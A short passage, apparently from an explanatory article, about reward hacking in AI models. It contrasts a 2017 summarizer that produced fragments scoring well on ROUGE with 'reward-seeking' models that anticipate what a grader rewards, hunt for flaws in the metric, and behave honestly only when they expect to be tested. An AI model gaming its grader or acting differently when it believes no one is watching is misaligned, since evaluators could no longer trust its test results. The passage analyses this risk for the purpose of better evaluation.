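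A more troubling possibility than a habit of cheating is what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model forms an idea of what its grader will reward and acts on it. The 2017 summarizer produced fragments without any idea of ROUGE, because the training updates made high-scoring text more likely. If it had been retrained on a repaired metric, fragments would no longer have earned a high score. A reward-seeking model would look for the next flaw. It could also behave perfectly in a test like Gray Swan's because it expects the test to reward honesty. A low cheating rate can't distinguish such a model from an honest one unless the test includes scenarios in which the model believes nobody is grading it.
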